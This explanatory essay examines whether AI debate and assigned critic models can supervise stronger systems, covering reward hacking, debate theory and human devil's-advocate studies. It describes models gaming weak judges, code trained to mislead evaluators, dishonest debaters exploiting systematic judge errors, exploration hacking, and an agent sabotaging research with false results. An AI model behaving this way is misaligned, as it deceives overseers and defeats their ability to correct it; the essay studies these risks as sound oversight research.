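# AI debate and assigned critics: can a designed opponent supply genuine dissent?

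## What problem are debate and critic models meant to solve?

AI debate and critic models are ways to supervise an AI system by assigning a second one to oppose it. One model offers an answer, another argues against it, and a judge reads the arguments and decides whether the answer is right. The judge may be a person or a less capable model. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check without help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Some researchers reserve the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems more intelligent than humans, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Most experiments so far pair large language models (LLMs) with somewhat weaker judges, so the broader sense fits them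 better.

### Learning to look right

The need for an opponent comes from the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgement instead. A person watches two short clips of the system at work and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the system is trained to maximise that function. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips.

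OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, reports that about 900 such choices were enough to teach a simulated figure a backflip. It also reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The robot need not have meant to deceive anyone, since the person rewarded what looked like a grasp. The researchers could fix the problem only because they had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

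This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. When the errors are a judge's, it is called judge hacking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem using three rewards. R* is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. R-human is the approval of a real person with limited time. R-train is the cheap substitute for that person's approval that training increases. If R-train resembles R-human more than it resembles R*, approval can rise without any improvement in correctness.

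They then showed this happening with programs. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the programs were correct. The students accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The models were small even for 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison with a control run. When the team trained a model for full correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding only the simple tests, not from reinforcement learning itself.

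Training searches for behaviours that score well, whether they solve the task or exploit a mistake that the supervisor makes reliably. A weaker supervisor misses more kinds of error, so there are more to exploit, and a more capable system is better able to find them. There is also less chance that anyone will notice, because noticing takes the ability that the supervisor lacks.

The judge does not have to be human. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdict serves as the reward. This is partly for a practical reason. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which no person can read fast enough to supply a training signal. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation,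 in which case the judge will usually be weaker than the model it judges. In the research paper of the same title, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking set in faster when they weakened the judge further.

When a task has a known solution, developers don't need debate or a judge, because reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) can check each answer against that solution. Researchers still test debate on such tasks, mostly mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, because they need the true answers to count how often the judge is wrong. It is still largely unknown whether the results carry over to research proposals or matters of taste, which have no answer key.

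### One faulty function, three arrangements

Suppose a model outputs a short function meant to return the largest number in a non-empty list, along with a claim that the function is correct. The function starts with a running best of 0, replaces it with each larger number in turn, and returns the final value. On the list 3, 7, 2 it returns 7. On the list −5, −2 it returns 0, when the right answer is −2. The judge, who reads code slowly, has not thought of negative numbers.

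In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it, though the judge may ask questions. The consultant walks through the loop and correctly shows that 3, 7, 2 gives 7 and that a list containing only 4 gives 4. If the judge asks about very long lists or repeated numbers, the consultant's replies are also true, and reassuring. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, the interaction has the structure of a consultancy. Experiments usually use consultancy as the baseline that debate has to beat.

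Debate puts two AIs before the judge with opposing answers and rewards one at the other's expense. One debater defends the function with much the same examples as the consultant. The other has to show that the function fails, and its best argument is probably the list −5, −2. The judge can check this by tracing a few lines of code on two numbers, without having to come up with the list. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the debaters speak for three rounds, read each other's earlier arguments, and reason in private before writing the part that the judge sees.

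A proposer produces an answer, and a critic examines or attacks it without having to offer a rival answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) includes a real example. The task was to build a tree (a branching structure of linked points) on n points so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given sum. The proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement plus one trivial case and passed the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through a small case that neither model had tried, found that the program failed, and rejected it.

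Code suits critics well because anyone can test a critic's claim by running the program on the input that is supposed to make it fail. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model that checks a program submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and a small script that prints one input. An outside judge then runs the program on that input and compares the result with a reference solution. The diagnosis is not scored separately, since the program can fail on that input for reasons other than the ones given. Few subjects outside code and mathematics offer anything so easy to check, so in most other subjects the judge has to weigh the criticism as an argument.

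### Who picks the side, and who uses the verdict

Experiments that look alike can differ in whether the speaker chose its position. A debater with an assigned side must defend it, whatever the debater would say if asked directly. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers is right half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Kenton and colleagues (2024) intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they conceded that it is a weak baseline. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed letting the AI choose what to argue for. A judge who always defers is then right as often as the consultant, which may be very often for a strong model. A protocol that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore do no better than open consultancy.

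In a two-sided debate, the debaters cannot both choose freely, so in open debate one picks an answer and the opponent has to argue for the other. A critic can have more freedom. Elasky and colleagues let theirs agree with the proposer, and both could win, so their "proposer-critic debate" is not strictly a contest. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues looks similar but has different incentives. The proposer's reward r is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six votes out of eight accept the function, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This reward assigns the critic to the opposing side, because it gains nothing by confirming a sound function, even if it is instructed to be fair.

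The purpose of the verdict also matters. A critic used at answering time helps someone decide whether to use the function now, and a false alarm can waste that person's time or lead them to reject good code. In training, the critic's arguments go to a judge whose verdict becomes a reward, and the user may never see the exchange. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who may even lie, and they would still count the method as working so long as the proposer learns to write correct functions. Many experiments test debate only at answering time, as a stand-in that takes fewer resources than training, and their results may not hold once the debaters have been trained to win.

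In a different family of methods also called "debate", several models discuss a question over a few rounds and then settle it by majority vote. If two of three models habitually start a running best at 0, they may well approve the function over the third's objection. When a judge decides instead, a single objection can prevail if it survives checking.

### When is an objection genuine?

A critic model objects because somebody built it to object, so one may reasonably doubt that its objections are dissent rather than a performance of it. The doubt is stronger when the critic is a copy of the model it criticises. Whether a designed opponent can supply genuine dissent depends on which of three tests "genuine" refers to, since an objection can pass one and fail another.

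- **Is it sincere?** Sincere dissent is an objection that the speaker holds, as opposed to one voiced because a role requires it.
- **Is it independent?** Independent dissent comes from a source whose errors are not shared with the source it criticises.
- **Is it informative?** Informative dissent makes the judge's verdict more accurate, whatever the speaker believes.

Sincerity is hard to establish in a language model. A practical substitute is to ask the model the question directly, without assigning it a role, and check whether it gives the answer it was defending. This tests consistency, which may be the most anyone can measure at present. Some critics clearly fail this test. *RedDebate* (2025), a system in which models argue to make their answers safer, instructs one agent always to disagree, whether or not the other side is correct. Human groups have long appointed a devil's advocate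 to do the same, and *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in that role can struggle to argue points they do not believe.

Suppose an agent that must always object reads the faulty function and points out that it fails on the list −5, −2. The objection is insincere but correct, and a judge who runs the function on that list will learn of the fault. Once the running best starts at the first number in the list, the function is correct, but the agent must still object. It might complain that the function breaks on an empty list, which the task has ruled out. The judge therefore learns nothing from the mere fact that the agent objects. If 40 of 100 functions are faulty and the critic objects to all 100, a function it objects to still has a 40% chance of being faulty. If a critic that was free to agree objected to 35 of the faulty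 functions and 5 of the sound ones, seven in eight of its objections would be right. A judge can learn only from the content of an assigned opponent's objections, so the opponent's usefulness depends far more on whether the judge checks them.

A critic that is free to agree can still be unreliable. In another exchange that Elasky and colleagues print, such a critic rejected a correct program because it traced the code by hand and left out a step that lowers a counter. When the proposer pointed to the missing step, the critic repeated the same mistake. Its role did not require it to object, so the objection appears sincere, but it would have misled any judge who did not run the program.

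Independence is harder to see in a single case because it concerns errors across many questions. If the critic is a second copy of the model that wrote the function, and that model tends to forget negative numbers, the copy may test 3, 7, 2 and then a list of zeros, and honestly report that it found no errors. Two models have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would predict given their accuracy, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The copy may still catch this fault, since checking a function is a different task from writing one. Its objection would then be informative even though the critic is not independent.

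A correct objection can also fail because the judge does not use it. In an example from Elasky and colleagues, a program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct answer was 1. The critic identified that input but misreported what the program would print. The judge drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for 0, though the code contained no such rule, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

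## Why might a contest between two AIs favour the true answer?

A judge who cannot check an objection gains little from hearing it. The original argument for debate is that competition will push the debaters towards a point the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

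The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope training will reach an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. At an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy.

An informal game with human players suggests why a lie might be hard to sustain. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge could not see it, but each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. Grass would continue above or below the spot, so the liar must also invent something about the neighbouring pixels. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater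 reveals it. Lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, though there was no formal test.

The judge has to award the win to a debater who exposes one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent made several other points that nobody answered. This rule may feel unnatural, since speakers in competitive debating lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. It keeps debates short, because the debaters can follow one line of argument down to its most disputed point and ignore the rest. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that a weaker one was misleading.

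AI systems in 2018 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so the paper's only measured experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one announced the true label while the other announced a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose between the labels. The lying player could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though the team counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

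Much of that gain came from making the liar commit to a label in advance. When the liar could change its label during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so the result applies to near-perfect play rather than to what training would produce. Some lies still worked well. A 5 could easily pass for an 8, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest player could not show the gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

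### A ledger of a million lines

An arithmetic example shows more exactly how a debate can narrow. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, dispute the total of a shop's ledger, which has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) lines. Alice says the shop took £73,000,400. Bob has added up the lines and knows the true figure is £73,000,000. The judge only has time to add a few pairs of numbers and compare one line with its receipt.

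Alice must first give a subtotal for each half of the ledger. She gives £36,500,400 for the first and £36,500,000 for the second, and the judge confirms that these add up to her total. Since the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too. Bob says the first half is wrong. Alice then gives subtotals for the two quarters in that half, the judge checks the addition again, and Bob says which quarter is wrong. After 20 halvings, one line is left. Alice has counted it as £200 received, but the receipt shows a £200 refund, which accounts for the £400 error, so the judge rules for Bob.

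Alice could have split the false amount between the two halves or put it all in one, but she could not have removed it, because her subtotals had to add up to a false total. If her total had been true, she could have given true subtotals at every step, and whichever halves Bob named, he would have ended at a line that matched its receipt. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

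The judge has done 20 additions and looked at one receipt. Without the debaters, a judge checking lines at random would have to check half the ledger for an even chance of finding a single wrong line. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one halving to the debate. Irving and colleagues use the same argument for counting the prime numbers below a very large number, where the judge ends by checking whether one number is prime.

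### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues generalise this argument with an analogy to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists often use this as a rough definition of feasible computation.

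Working alone, the judge can settle only those questions that H can answer directly. These make up the class P. If an AI may also supply a piece of evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find, such as large sudoku puzzles. An opponent makes the test stricter, since the evidence now has to survive every possible reply. With more rounds, the condition for a claim about question q to stand becomes:

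∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The first debater has a winning strategy if it can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each reply, so that the judge ends by accepting the claim whatever the opponent says. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas that express this alternation cover PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate with optimal play can therefore answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge does only a polynomial amount of work.

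For example, in the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, because that depends on a vast number of possible continuations. But if two very strong players carry on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end, and that one game is evidence about all the others they could have played.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and it treats the judge as an algorithm whose outputs define what is true at the end of each line of argument. It does not guarantee that training will produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They infer from it that, at least in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what a developer can supervise.

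Human judges may also fall short of the judge the theorem assumes. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, the true reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, or identifying the questions on which people judge badly. Having something concrete to check may also help. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, though the sample was small.

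### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the ledger dispute because he had added up every line. Suppose instead that he hasn't, but has seen thousands of ledgers and can tell that something is wrong with this one. He can't explain to the judge how he knows. One line is false, and neither he nor Alice knows which. At each halving, Bob has to guess which half contains the false line, and one wrong guess takes the debate into a part of the ledger with no error. His chance of guessing correctly all 20 times is about one in a million.

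The judge cannot solve this by trusting Bob, because a dishonest Bob could claim that a sound ledger contained an error he couldn't locate. The judge couldn't tell the two cases apart, since Bob would make the same claim in both and any line the judge checked would almost certainly be correct. A judge who sided with Bob would let a debater defeat any long argument just by expressing doubt, while one who sided with Alice would accept any long argument whose flaw was hidden well enough.

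This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates with human debaters and judges. They found no fix for it, though they had fixed several other dishonest tactics. One of those tactics was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. They countered it with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went after that. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to a class of problems even larger than PSPACE, again with unlimited computing power.

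A dishonest debater can build one of these arguments without knowing where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the smaller claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with other claims. If the answer is wrong and the debater has used ten such claims, all independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. The debater is therefore almost certainly arguing from some false premises, but it can defend each of them in good faith because it doesn't know which they are.

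Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. An efficient test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater says that it is, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which. They don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge might well notice that the dishonest argument depends on a much harder problem than the honest one. Their physics debates worried them more. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and the honest arguments were also long. Two partly written honest arguments already contained more than 20 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident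 in a claim for the honest side to win.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to a much smaller complexity class called MA. This roughly covers questions for which a debater could write out the whole proof for a judge to check, with some random sampling. Debate could still be valuable within that limit, because a model can write out and search far more than a person can read. But it would not bring out everything a model knows, especially things it learned by recognising patterns, as Bob did with ledgers.

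### Two replies: cheaper honesty and stated doubts

The first theoretical reply concerns how much work the honest debater has to do. In the 2018 proof, this work could grow exponentially, so adding one symbol to the question might double it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side takes exponentially many. They are called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

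Theorists in this line of work model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question it is given. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model and aims to solve broad classes of problems while asking the oracle few questions. For example, a team of people could check whether every sentence in a long report agrees with its cited source by making 100,000 small judgements, but nobody wants to pay for that many. In a debate, one AI, Alice, works through the whole procedure and predicts what a person would say at each step. A second AI, Bob, does the same and points to a step where he thinks her prediction is wrong. A person then judges only that step.

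This works if some procedure would give the right answer, a person can judge each step, and the honest debater can carry out the whole procedure. The 2023 protocols also cover procedures that involve chance. The original halving argument did not, because two honest runs of a random process can differ without either being wrong. The protocols don't help with Bob's intuition about the ledger, because he cannot turn it into steps he can check.

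*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses that problem by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then chooses a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues with that claim. The rewards depend on how good the estimates turn out to be.

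Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument that needs 1,000 smaller claims to be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick one and would be wrong 999 times in 1,000. He can now give each claim a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is about 37%, so Alice has not established her conclusion. To win, she would have to show that Bob's estimates were poor by identifying claims that were much more or much less likely than he said, and she doesn't know enough to do that.

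However, a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument. Alice might know that all 1,000 claims were true, but the difference between 99.9% and certainty is too small for a few checks to reveal. The protocol therefore has to assume that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument based on 20 separate pieces of evidence, any 15 of which would be enough, is stable, while a proof that needs every one of its 1,000 steps to hold is not.

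Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but not unsafe, since it then gives no answer instead of a false one. How much less useful it becomes depends on how many important arguments are unstable. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were long, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have undermined them. If this is typical of hard questions, prover-estimator debate will often give no answer to the questions people most need help with.

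### How few judgements, and what if they are wrong?

A debate protocol is also of little use if it takes too much of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this burden by Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read from the question and the debate to decide correctly. The full debate may be far longer than the part the judge reads.

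Their basic method is a form of cross-examination. Any yes-or-no computation on a fixed number of bits can be laid out as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate where the output does not follow from the inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate and three bits, its two inputs and the output Alice gave. In a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, naming a gate takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. In the ledger dispute, Alice would write a running total after every line, Bob would name a line where the total went wrong, and the judge would check that entry and one addition.

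Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds at most a fixed number of bits. They also show that no protocol can use far fewer bits when the answer depends on every part of the question. Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

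The fewer judgements a verdict depends on, the more damage one mistaken judgement can do. Suppose the judge of the ledger dispute reads refunds as payments, and one line in a thousand is a refund. This judge is right about 99.9% of lines. Alice's false entry is a refund that she counted as money received. Bob finds the error and leads the debate to that line, but he loses because the judge misreads it too. A dishonest debater trained against this judge would learn to put its false entries on refund lines, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

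*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes one possible remedy. The remedy assumes that human judgement is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that picks out up to a share ε of the questions, and may overwrite the judge's answer to any of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when her argument would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

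With ε at one in a thousand, Bob could pick out the refund lines and correct the judge. But a dishonest Bob could also pick a thousand good lines, lead the debate to one of them and overwrite the judge's correct answer. Alice could never establish an exact total, even a true one. She could still establish that the shop took more than £70 million, as long as no small group of lines could change that conclusion. As in prover-estimator debate, the protection rules out fragile arguments.

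It is also unclear which questions ε should cover. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they usually encounter, but trained debaters might steer them towards strange questions they nearly always get wrong. A reader of the post asked how to measure ε for questions with no known answers. One reply suggested giving some of the questions to larger teams with more time and expertise and comparing the answers. This would help only if those teams did not make the same mistakes.

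Another possible remedy is to use several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three misread refunds, so will the majority, and adding a hundred more judges with the same habit won't help. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make this point about shared biases in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also stress that a jury must handle the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not just average ones. They leave open how confident jurors should be, whether they should discuss the case before voting, and whether people and AI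 models should sit together. Researchers have only begun to test such juries.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

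1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. In this setting, a system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

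The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim, and only if people judge the final questions well enough and obfuscated arguments do not win. The first claim is about training. A model might engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for this by holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence she had not been holding back stronger arguments. They add that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

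The third and fourth claims depend on where the developer uses the system. In the sketch, one copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the developers reset everything. The questions exclude value judgements, where people's errors might be more systematic. These limits are meant to ensure that a few bad outputs do little harm before further training corrects the model. They would not be enough where one mistake could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis.

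### Opposed incentives and matched ability

In these proofs, the "honest" debater is the one defending the true answer, regardless of what it believes. The proofs guarantee that this debater has a strategy that wins whatever its opponent does. In the digit experiment, the honest player was a search program that the researchers had assigned to defend the true label.

Incentives matter much more. If Bob earned a reward whenever the judge accepted Alice's total, he would do best to say nothing, and the judge would never see the refund. The debaters' rewards have to conflict, but they don't need instructions to disagree. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, even the same one, and saw this as an advantage because it assigns neither debater to deceive the judge.

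Bob also has to be capable enough to find the false half. If he can check only 1,000 lines and Alice can check them all, she can put the false entry somewhere he hasn't looked. The 2023 protocols let the dishonest side have far more computing power, but only because the honest side can still carry out the whole procedure. The usual way to match the debaters is to train a model against a copy of itself, so that each side faces a stronger opponent as it improves. But two copies may have the same blind spots, and then neither will find what is wrong with the refund.

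This argument requires the debaters to make an effort, but they don't have to be sincere. If Bob believed the total was false and found the refund but decided not to mention it, he would be sincere but of no use to the judge. Exploration hacking is therefore a serious problem for the safety case, which depends on the debaters using the best arguments they can find.

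## Must dissent be sincere to improve a decision?

The theory of debate requires an opponent to make an effort, whether or not it believes its case. John Stuart Mill thought belief mattered too. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that anyone who wants to understand a disputed question must hear objections "from persons who actually believe them". He thought hearing them from one's own teachers was not enough, because teachers put the other side's case in their own words and supply the refutation with it.

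Mill's reason was largely practical. Believers argue in earnest and do their utmost, so the listener hears the objection in its most persuasive form. Where a truth has no opponents left, he thought people should imagine some as a substitute and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He regretted that teachers had abandoned older devices for this purpose, such as Socrates' questioning, which showed people that they did not understand their own opinions. He also admired the Roman orator Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own to win in court.

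Mill's argument for sincere opponents applies only partly to AI oversight. He wanted listeners to understand why their opinions were true, and he did not think it was enough to hold the right view without being able to answer the objections to it. A judge in an AI debate only has to reach the right verdict. Mill also made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side and students could learn from the proofs alone. Researchers have tested AI debate mostly on questions with known answers, many of them mathematical, so they have mostly tested it where Mill would have expected an opponent's sincerity to matter least.

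### The same words from a different speaker

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate can replace a sincere dissenter. In *Spirituality & Health*'s "How to Make the Best Decisions", she describes two experiments published in 2001. In one, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth's team had picked a case that made people favour a low sum, and every participant started below $150,000.

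Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When B dissented, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

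Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an apparently real dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and their thoughts covered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the low sum they had started with, so the exercise seems to have helped them defend the position it was meant to make them doubt.

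In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it would help if a group knew what a devil's advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same script in every version that included dissent. In one version, the accomplice appeared to be an ordinary member who disagreed. In the other three, the group knew that the experimenter had appointed her as devil's advocate. In the first of these, the group also knew that she privately agreed with the majority. In the second, they knew that she believed the case she was making, and in the third, they knew nothing about her views.

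At the end, the participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the groups with an apparently real dissenter proposed more solutions, and theirs were also more creative. What the groups knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion made no difference on any measure. Nemeth writes that almost everyone had expected it to matter.

The most useful comparison for the question of sincerity is between the ordinary dissenter and the advocate who believed her case. The group believed that both speakers held the same opinion, and both typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue. Knowing that she was sincere therefore did not restore the benefit once the group also knew that she had been given the job.

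Neither experiment used a sincere dissenter. The "authentic" dissenter was a set of prepared messages in one and an accomplice with a script in the other. Nemeth's results show that people think differently when they believe dissent is real and unprompted, and a good actor can make them believe that. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard recalls persuading her college class in 1993 to ban comments that the speaker did not believe. She did not believe her own argument, but the class kept the ban for the rest of the year.

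It is also hard to tell whether the dissent improved anyone's decision. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and a long list of creative solutions to a management problem may not include the best one. Nemeth argues, plausibly, that balanced thinking leads to better decisions, but her participants' thoughts and solutions are only indirect evidence of this.

### Groups that really disagreed

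A scripted dissenter can't notice a weak reply and press the point. Two German experiments gave dissenters more room to do this by forming groups from people who disagreed before they met. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate, so the team could compare real and appointed dissent in one experiment.

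They measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence was an important link between dissent and search, presumably because a group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look for evidence against it. In their overview of research on the same bias, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) conclude that appointed dissent also reduces it, but by less than real dissent.

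This finding is less negative than Nemeth's, in which devil's advocates made people more inclined to defend their first opinion. The two teams measured different things, and the German advocates were group members instead of characters in a script. Either difference might explain why the results differ.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. People first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some groups of each kind. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that disagreed and had a devil's advocate.

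Here the appointed role seems to have added something to real disagreement. It may have stopped the group from settling the disagreement too early, or made it easier for a doubtful member to speak, but the result is consistent with either explanation. Less escalation is also not always better, since a losing investment sometimes recovers, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

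### Is an appointed critic better than none?

Appointed critics have done much better in research on business strategy. The best-known summary is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

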